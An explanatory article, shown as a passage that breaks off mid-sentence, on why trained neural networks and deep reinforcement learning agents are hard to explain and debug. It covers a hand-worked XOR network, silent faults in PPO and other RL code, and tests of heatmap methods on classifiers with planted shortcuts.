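# Why deep networks and deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to explain, debug and improve

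## What it takes to debug a trained network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, and only slightly on instructions that a programmer wrote. Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. These networks recognise images, translate, write text and play games. Deep reinforcement learning uses them to choose actions. An agent tries actions in a game or simulator and receives rewards, and training shifts its network towards behaviour that earns more reward.

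When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can step through it, find the line responsible and change it. A trained network's code may be correct while the mistake is somewhere in the weights, which nobody chose. In the words of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training photographs but would fail on photographs of fish in the sea.

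### A network small enough to read

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the activations of the previous layer as input, and a "deep" network is one with several layers.

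Here is a complete network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The two ReLU terms are the network's two hidden neurons, called hidden because they sit between the input and the output. The network has only four possible inputs, so a reader can compute its output for each one by hand.

| x1 | x2 | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
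| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on, which is the XOR function. The weights make it easy to see why. The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second becomes active only when both are, and its output weight of −2 then cancels the count of 2. The course slides *Multilayer Perceptrons*, by Cinar and Gaussier, quote a standard textbook's geometric explanation. The hidden layer maps the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, [1, 0], so a weighted sum of the hidden values can produce the correct output. Without a hidden layer, no choice of weights would compute XOR.

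Suppose the −2 had come out as −1. The network would then output 1 on the input (1, 1), computing "at least one" instead of "exactly one". The fault is quick to find because only that input gives a wrong answer, only that input activates the second neuron, and that neuron has a single outgoing weight.

A person picked these weights, whereas training starts from random ones. It computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss. Training adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process. The procedure doesn't reward a neuron for having a role that a person could name, such as "both inputs are on".

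### Why the reading does not carry over

Each ReLU is on for some inputs, passing its sum along, and off for the rest, outputting zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network only multiplies and adds, so a patient person can understand it by going through the patterns one at a time. But the number of patterns grows exponentially with depth.

Trained networks become hard to explain at surprisingly small sizes. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes several trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, the researchers worked case by case and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, very close to the measured rate. With 32 weights and three numbers, they had to use approximate symmetries to keep the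 work manageable, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the result. With 432 weights and ten numbers, they worked out what only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do (one roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest). Most of the other 11 were densely connected to one another, and the researchers couldn't explain them in the same way.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights, that is at least as good as the estimate from running random examples with the same amount of computation. This is a severe standard, and an engineer chasing one bug needs much less. Still, the 432-weight network does a task that any current language model does easily, and language models have billions of weights. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described models the size of the 432-weight network as remarkably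 challenging to interpret in full.

A trained network can also support too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on the same "exactly one" function as above. They tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways of reading the neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fitted the activations. They found an average of about 536 per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, though the effect levelled off after four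 functions.

Méloux and colleagues allow that it may not matter if several explanations fit the same behaviour, provided an explanation only needs to predict what the model does and give some control over it. That seems roughly right for debugging, except that these explanations can imply different repairs, and someone then has to run a test to distinguish them.

Someone debugging a network must also decide which parts to examine. In the worked example, each hidden neuron has one function. But Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that in large networks neither single neurons nor whole layers are natural units to study, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one piece of information may be spread over many neurons.

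### What reinforcement learning adds

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in some state s, described by a set of features such as positions or pixels. It chooses an action a, receives a reward r, which is a single number, and arrives in a new state s′. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. Its goal is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

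return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the next one is multiplied by about 0.37. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

One well-known algorithm, Q-learning, estimates these action-values from experience. After every step it corrects the old estimate a little:

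Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, minus the old estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, a network computes the Q-values, the policy, or both.

Debugging a deep reinforcement learning agent involves all the difficulties of reading a network, plus others. A developer can list an image classifier's mistakes because each training photograph comes with its correct label. An agent receives a reward for what it did but isn't shown what it should have done, so its developer has no such list. A low return may result from a bad policy or just a hard level.

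The consequences of an action may also appear many moves later. A board game lost at move 60 may have been lost at move 20, with zero reward at every move in between. The algorithm has to use its own value estimates to assign blame to earlier moves, and the update rule moves each estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. An error about one state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it, and the behaviour may look wrong far from where the error began.

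Reinforcement learning agents are also hard to debug because an agent's policy determines which states it visits, and so what it can learn from, whereas a classifier's training photographs stay the same whatever it predicts. If an agent never opens a certain door, it collects no experience of the room behind it, and its value estimates for that room are guesses. This complicates both diagnosis and repair, because changing the policy changes the data. A developer who fixes one thing and resumes training is no longer comparing two versions on the same examples.

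### Explanations that a test can overturn

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, in terms that a person can understand and test. Saulières calls an explanation local if it concerns one decision (this car braked because of the shape at the left edge of the image) and global if it concerns the whole model (this car brakes for anything that moves within ten metres). A local explanation, even a correct one, is not enough to draw conclusions about the next decision. Most of these explanations are also post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is to make the model readable from the start, for instance by building it as a short list of rules.

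A post-hoc explanation can be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computed, and plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, several of the main techniques for explaining networks can similarly produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

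Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation meant for debugging has to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. Their example is an imaginary network that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be either masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron pushes the output towards the masculine form. The neuron could be detecting doctors, in which case the network is biased, or men, in which case the neuron is working correctly. Both explanations fit all the training data. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would distinguish them, because the neuron should activate only if it detects doctors. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows whether switching the neuron off would remove a bias or damage correct translations.

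Lee and colleagues ask for a part of the model that behaves stably, interventions with predictable effects, and success criteria fixed in advance. They rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and conclude that none meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements rather than measurements, and several are "maybe".

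Three tools for running such tests recur throughout the field, and the worked network can show each of them.

- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they can read some piece of information from them. A probe on the first hidden neuron detects "both inputs are on" without error, by checking whether the activation exceeds 1.5. Yet it is the second neuron that pulls the output down to zero in that case. A probe shows that information is present, which is weaker than showing what the model does with it.
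- **Ablation** means switching off part of a network to see what depends on it. With the second neuron fixed at zero, the outputs for the four inputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the answer for (1, 1) changes.
- **Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. On the input (1, 0), adding 0.5 to the second neuron's activation moves the output from 1 to 0, with every weight left as it was.

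Results are rarely so clean at scale. In the discussion under ARC's post, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader who tried to interpret the 432-weight network reported that almost every ablation hurt its accuracy dramatically. This suggests that all the parts matter but gives little indication of what each one does. Lee and colleagues note that steering can work on some inputs and fail or cause side effects on others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which scores explanations by intervening on a model and comparing the results with what the explanation predicts, found that the scores can depend on which interventions the tester draws, so a score means little unless the tester reports which ones they used.

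### Locating, repairing, checking

Debugging a trained network takes three steps, and many published explanations complete only the first or none at all. The first step is to locate the fault by naming a specific cause, such as a set of weights, a direction in the activations, a batch of training examples or a badly chosen reward, and showing with a test that the failure depends on it. Someone who finds an odd-looking heatmap still needs to run that test.

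The second task is to repair the fault by changing the weights, the data, the training or the activations. A developer may know exactly which information a model fails to use and still have no way to make the model use it. Developers can also repair a fault without locating it. For example, they may collect more varied data and retrain, and the fault disappears without anyone knowing why. When this works and takes fewer resources than explaining the fault, the explanation has no added value for debugging, though it may still be of scientific interest.

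The third step is to check that the repair works on new inputs and harms nothing else. In the faulty version of the worked network, which has −1 in place of −2, halving the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 0.5 gives the right answer on (1, 1), because 0.5·2 − 1 = 0. But it also lowers the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5. A tester who retests only (1, 1), the input from the bug report, will miss these new errors. Running all four inputs takes seconds and reveals them. Nobody can run every possible input through an image classifier, a language model or an agent, so testers check a sample, and how well the check works depends on how well they guess where the repair might have done damage.

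## Reinforcement learning programs that fail without an error message

When an agent behaves badly, the cause may be a mistake in the program that trained it. A developer can read the code line by line, but such mistakes seldom cause a crash. Training continues and produces a weaker agent, or a normal agent with wrong numbers in its log. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, is a useful example because even its success had a different cause from the one most researchers had assumed.

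### What made PPO work

PPO changes the policy network directly, making an action more probable if it led to a higher return than expected. The data come from the current policy and are a poor guide to how a very different policy would do, so one oversized update can ruin the agent. An older algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits how far the action probabilities may move in each update. PPO aims for the same effect with less computation. For every action in the data it computes

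ρ = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that the update has nothing to gain from pushing it further. PPO earned higher returns than TRPO, and the usual explanation was the clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the standard PPO code with the paper that introduced the algorithm. They listed nine choices in the code that the paper barely described or left out. For instance, the code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales the observations, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate as training proceeds. Hardly any of these choices are specific to PPO, so they could be added to TRPO too. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without these choices on three simulated robots, averaging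 each result over at least 80 agents.

| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra choices | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra choices | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Earlier comparisons had in effect set the top row against the bottom one, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the extra choices, PPO's lead over plain TRPO becomes −56, 99 and 88, so the choices account for the whole lead on Walker2d, about four fifths of it on Hopper and three fifths on Humanoid. When the choices are added to TRPO instead, it makes up about half the gap on Walker2d and nine tenths on Hopper, and overtakes PPO on Humanoid. That version of TRPO also had one extra adjustment of its own, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. By either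 measure, the clipping deserves much less credit than it had received.

Engstrom and colleagues then removed the clipping and tuned the other choices. The agents did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. Part of the reason they could do this well without clipping is that each round of updates begins with the new policy identical to the old one, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, however large that step is. In the training runs they measured, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

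A developer who writes PPO from its published description may therefore get a weaker agent and no sign that anything is missing. Even with this list, it's hard to know which omission matters. Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test every combination of four of the nine choices. They also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation of both algorithms.

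### The same program, ten times

Random variation between training runs makes it even harder to tell whether a code change has helped. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. One split can't show how often this happens, but researchers at the time often compared algorithms on five runs or fewer, and a developer who tests a bug fix on three seeds can easily be misled in the same way.

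Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and obtained average returns of 1939, 834 and 205. Learning curves can also mislead. On a swimming task, returns of around 130 looked like successful learning, but videos showed the robot curled up and flailing.

### One wrong constant

A program that implements its algorithm correctly can also fail because of one badly chosen number. Suppose that after its next move an agent will be five steps from a treasure worth 10 and one step from a treasure worth 1, and that it can collect only one. With discount factor γ, the large treasure contributes 10·γ⁵ to the return and the small one contributes γ.

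| Discount factor γ | Large treasure, 10·γ⁵ | Small treasure, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.3 |

If someone has typed 0.3 instead of 0.99 for the discount factor, the discounted value of the small treasure is about twelve times that of the large one, so the agent takes the small one. The two values are equal when γ⁴ = 0.1, so any discount factor below about 0.56 produces this behaviour.

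Nothing in the program fails. Training finds the best policy for its objective, the value estimates are accurate for that objective, and the learning curve rises and levels off. A developer would suspect a score of 1 only if they knew that 10 was possible. In some layouts the agent would even seem to work correctly, because at γ = 0.3 it still goes for the large treasure if it is at most one step further away than the small one. Even if an explanation of the network correctly showed that the agent prefers nearby treasure, the developer would still have to trace that preference to a constant in the training code.

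### Common faults and automatic checkers

To find out what developers get wrong in practice, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, went through 761 posts and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub. After they removed crashes in the libraries, general programming errors and unclear cases, 27 faults remained, which they sorted into 11 types under four headings:

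- **Interacting with the environment**, such as failing to detect that an episode has ended.
- **Exploring**, such as never trying random actions, or giving them up too early.
- **Updating the networks**, such as using a wrong update rule or changing the wrong network. This was the largest group.
- **The output layer**, such as squashing the output into a range that cannot represent the rewards.

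In one of the Stack Overflow posts, an agent learning to balance a pole got stuck at a mediocre score. The developer had programmed it to always take the action its network rated highest, so it never learned whether other actions were better. The accepted answer was to add random actions and make them rarer as training went on. Of 19 practitioners whom Nikanjam and colleagues surveyed, 89% had encountered this fault and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix. Three respondents said the list of faults left out problems with how developers define the task, including its rewards. Nikanjam and colleagues did not count these as program faults, though a badly chosen reward can harm an agent just as much.

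Some of these faults leave traces in the statistics of a training run. RLExplorer, a tool that Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built, attaches to a running program and compares such statistics with what healthy training usually looks like. An agent's choices should become less random over time, for example, so randomness that stays level or rises triggers a warning. The tool also issues warnings when:

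- the agent repeats the same actions over and over;
- the exploration rate falls too quickly;
- the network's outputs on a fixed set of states change sharply between updates;
- the reward stays far below a known maximum.

RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults from Stack Overflow, including a discount factor wrongly set to 1. It missed the fault in a program that calculated discounted rewards incorrectly, although it did warn that learning was going badly. Bouchoucha and colleagues point out that one symptom can have several causes. They did not measure how often the tool gives warnings about programs that have no faults.

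They also gave 15 practitioners a program with five planted faults. The participants found 0.87 faults on average in 15 minutes of debugging by hand, then another 3.13 in ten more minutes with RLExplorer. The difference is large, but the researchers had marked where the faults were, and the participants already knew the program by the time they received the tool.

### How reliable debugging is in late 2026

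In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) planted faults in the data that pass between the simulated environment and the code that trains the agent. For instance, an observation might arrive one step late, or a reward might arrive as zero. They then trained agents with a widely used version of PPO on four simulated tasks, corrupting anywhere from one value to every value.

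Learning curves revealed few of these faults. Unless every value was wrong, a requirement that the return improve by a preset amount caught at most one faulty run in ten, and a comparison with ten healthy runs caught at most 21%. The variation that Henderson and colleagues described is the reason: changing one value typically moved the final return by about as much as changing the seed, or less. With every reward replaced by zero, the log for a pendulum task showed a return of 0, the best possible score, for agents that really scored between −1196 and −1639. (A flat line at 0 does at least look odd.)

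Gou and Lu's remedy is to keep one record at the environment and another at the trainer, and to compare them step by step. This caught all 585 faulty runs on which they tried it and located the first wrong value in each, with no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since they define these faults as differences between the two records. But the method doesn't require a fault-free run for comparison, and it added a median of only 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. Such faults also occur in real software. For example, version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, had a mode in which the reported statistics left out the first reward of almost every episode.

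Most of the faults did little harm to the agents. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks of the learning curve, 723 produced agents that scored within the normal range or above it in a clean test. This may reassure someone who only wants a working agent, but it is less reassuring for a researcher comparing two algorithms, because a fault in the rewards or logs of one can look like a difference between the two. The tasks were simple, with frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold where rewards are rare or episodes are long.

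A discount factor of 0.3 would pass the comparison of records, because the environment and the trainer would still record the same observations, actions and rewards. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), a paper on the further training of language models, describes runs in which the loss and weight updates stay within normal bounds but the model learns nothing useful. Checks on the training process miss this failure and only a separate evaluation of the model reveals it, so developers need both.

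Predicting failures from training statistics remains unreliable. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the best language model scored 0.67 at predicting which language-model training runs would later fail, and a conventional statistical method scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These failures eventually became visible in the run's own statistics, for example as a collapsing reward, and silent faults are presumably harder to predict. Researchers also rarely test learned fault detectors on programs that were absent from the detectors' training data, according to *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026).

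### Scoring an explanation by the repair

None of these checks explains the agent's decisions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, to test whether explanations would help. Most earlier studies, including several with game-playing agents, asked people to predict what an agent would do or to spot its flaws. In EvalXRL, a language model working as a coding agent receives a broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, such as heatmaps or a readable decision tree that imitates the policy. The language model can use the method repeatedly within a fixed budget, edit the code, retrain the agent and submit the result.

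The discount of 0.3 is one of the planted faults, in a small grid world with treasures worth 10 and 1. Other faults in the same world include clipping the rewards, which makes the two treasures hard to tell apart, and cutting the large reward to 1.5. In a simulated data centre, a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. In another case, the cooling agent was trained on summer weather but has to work in winter, and the code contains no error. Rachum and colleagues class several of the faults as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

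The score depends only on how well the repaired agent performs:

score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

If the healthy agent averages 10, the broken one 1 and the repaired one 7, the repair recovers 6 of the 9 lost points and scores about 0.67. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. The coding agent also attempts each repair without an explanation method. If it scores 0.5 that way, the explanation method gets credit only for the extra 0.17. The coding agent makes another attempt after reading a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on the score. The plan is to repeat every combination of fault and method at least six times.

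Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. To detect this, they also record the score without the cut-off at 0.

The comparison with no method at all is the best part of the design, and that baseline may be hard to beat. The coding agent can read all the source code, and a capable one might notice a discount factor of 0.3 before it opens any explanation. It may also remember common bugs from its training data. The summer-to-winter fault seems like a fairer test because the code contains no suspicious line. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults may not resemble those in deployed systems, and that an explanation useful to a language model may not be useful to a person.

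EvalXRL had no results when it came out, and no pilot run had appeared by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that don't include explanation methods. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tested 19 leading models on 42 problems in which they tried to repair a network by editing its weights directly. Most of the models located the fault. Most failures came later, when a model undid a correct edit because the score had not changed yet. A better explanation of the fault might not have prevented these failures, because the model had already found the right place to edit.

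## Heatmaps tested on image classifiers with planted faults

A classifier can be faulty even if the program that trained it is correct, for instance because the training photographs contain a shortcut. Feature attribution, a popular way to look for such faults, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Heatmaps are easy to read and often look convincing. To test whether they can be trusted, researchers have planted faults in classifiers, so that they know what a good heatmap should show.

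### How a pixel gets its score

The simplest score is the gradient. For each pixel, backpropagation computes how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This describes tiny changes only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

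Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

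Shapley values, which come from the economics of sharing costs, also compare the input with a baseline. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning, and proved that it is the only method in a certain class with a set of desirable properties.

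Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the Shapley calculation considers both orders in which the inputs can change.

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

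Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line. This answer and the Shapley answer both make sense, since changing x2 from 3 to 2 has no effect but changing it to 0 takes the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so practical versions of the Shapley calculation have to approximate. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

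Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived integrated gradients, a method for making heatmaps, from axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad heatmap from a good heatmap of a bad model. The axioms don't settle which heatmaps are good either. Several sets of them single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes in advance the class of methods and the path along which gradients are integrated. Another approach is to plant a fault in the model, so that the tester knows what the model is doing wrong and can check whether the heatmap shows it.

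### The source tag in the horse photographs

Heatmaps have also exposed faults that nobody planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a deep network with an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides it among the inputs. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

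The researchers then cut the tag out of the images, which significantly weakened the older classifier's decision but had almost no effect on the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut, treating plain blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the photographs at the borders, and in pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the shortcut. They found it only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

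These faults suited heatmaps well because both were visible and confined to one part of the image, and a simple edit was enough to test each diagnosis. Once someone knows about the tag, cropping it out of the training photographs and retraining is also a fairly obvious repair.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap that highlights a bird looks right to most people, even if it has nothing to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether heatmaps depend on the network. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had learned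 no real connection between images and labels, so its heatmaps should look very different from those of a normally trained network.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the last layer that preserves position. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Its heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

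With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible much longer. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows through even when the gradient is noise. An analyst who only looked at the picture could easily mistake it for a real explanation. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

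Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier, whose heatmaps changed a great deal when the weights were random. Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the network, but a developer also needs to know whether the heatmap helps to find a fault.

### Planted bugs and the people looking for them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault. They trained a classifier on images of birds placed against the sky and dogs placed in a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them as a shortcut. In separate experiments, they mislabeled 10% of the training images, reset some of a trained network's weights, and tested a network on images unlike its training data.

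They also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Background reveals the label | Background highlighted | Doubted the classifier, but some still recommended it |
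| Wrong training labels | Almost the same picture as with correct labels | Rejected it because of its predictions |
| Reset weights | No change for guided backpropagation and several related methods | Rejected it because of its predictions |
| Unfamiliar images | Often a similar picture, with a very different ranking of pixels | Rejected it because of its predictions |

The heatmaps revealed the background shortcut better than any other fault, yet it was the fault participants were least sure about. They gave the classifier with this fault median ratings of 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a healthy classifier. Most said that the heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the image, but this didn't reliably lead them to reject the classifier. With the other faults, they could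 see that the predicted breed was wrong, so they hardly needed a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on heatmaps when the task involves a subject they know less about than dogs.

A developer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To plant a shortcut in a network that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image from a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images produced the answer paired with it in training more than 85% of the time, and as healthy if this happened less than 10%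 of the time.

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of a faulty network highlighted it, but those of a healthy network often did too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to a heatmap showing only the tag was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the healthy one, where 1 means identical. A developer who saw either heatmap would probably conclude that the network relied on the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods revealed it reliably.

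On images without the tag, the researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and healthy networks and concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. Their numbers are less decisive, because for three of the four attribution methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers class this as weak, so the fault had apparently changed the heatmaps. But a developer with just one network has no healthy copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

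The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Those who saw no explanation gave the faulty dog classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. Heatmaps lowered this to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, so it can only help if someone thinks of the right concept to test.

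### What attribution scores leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of these difficulties are general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

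Two networks that behave differently can get the same Shapley and integrated gradients scores, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell them apart. The "exactly one" network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), outputs 0 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). In the Shapley calculation, whichever input is switched on first raises the output to 1 and the other lowers it back to 0, so each input's average score is 0. Integrated gradients also gives both inputs a score of 0, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and −1 for the second. A network that always outputs 0 gets the same scores, even though its output never changes and switching off either input of the "exactly one" network changes the output to 1.

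The theorem concerns how a model's output responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. For any two possible responses, such as rising and falling, there are two models that respond in those ways but get the same score for the feature, so no rule based on the score can beat random guessing in the worst case. For example, if a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging each model that is sensitive to a feature, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging at least one insensitive model.

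The proof needs two assumptions:

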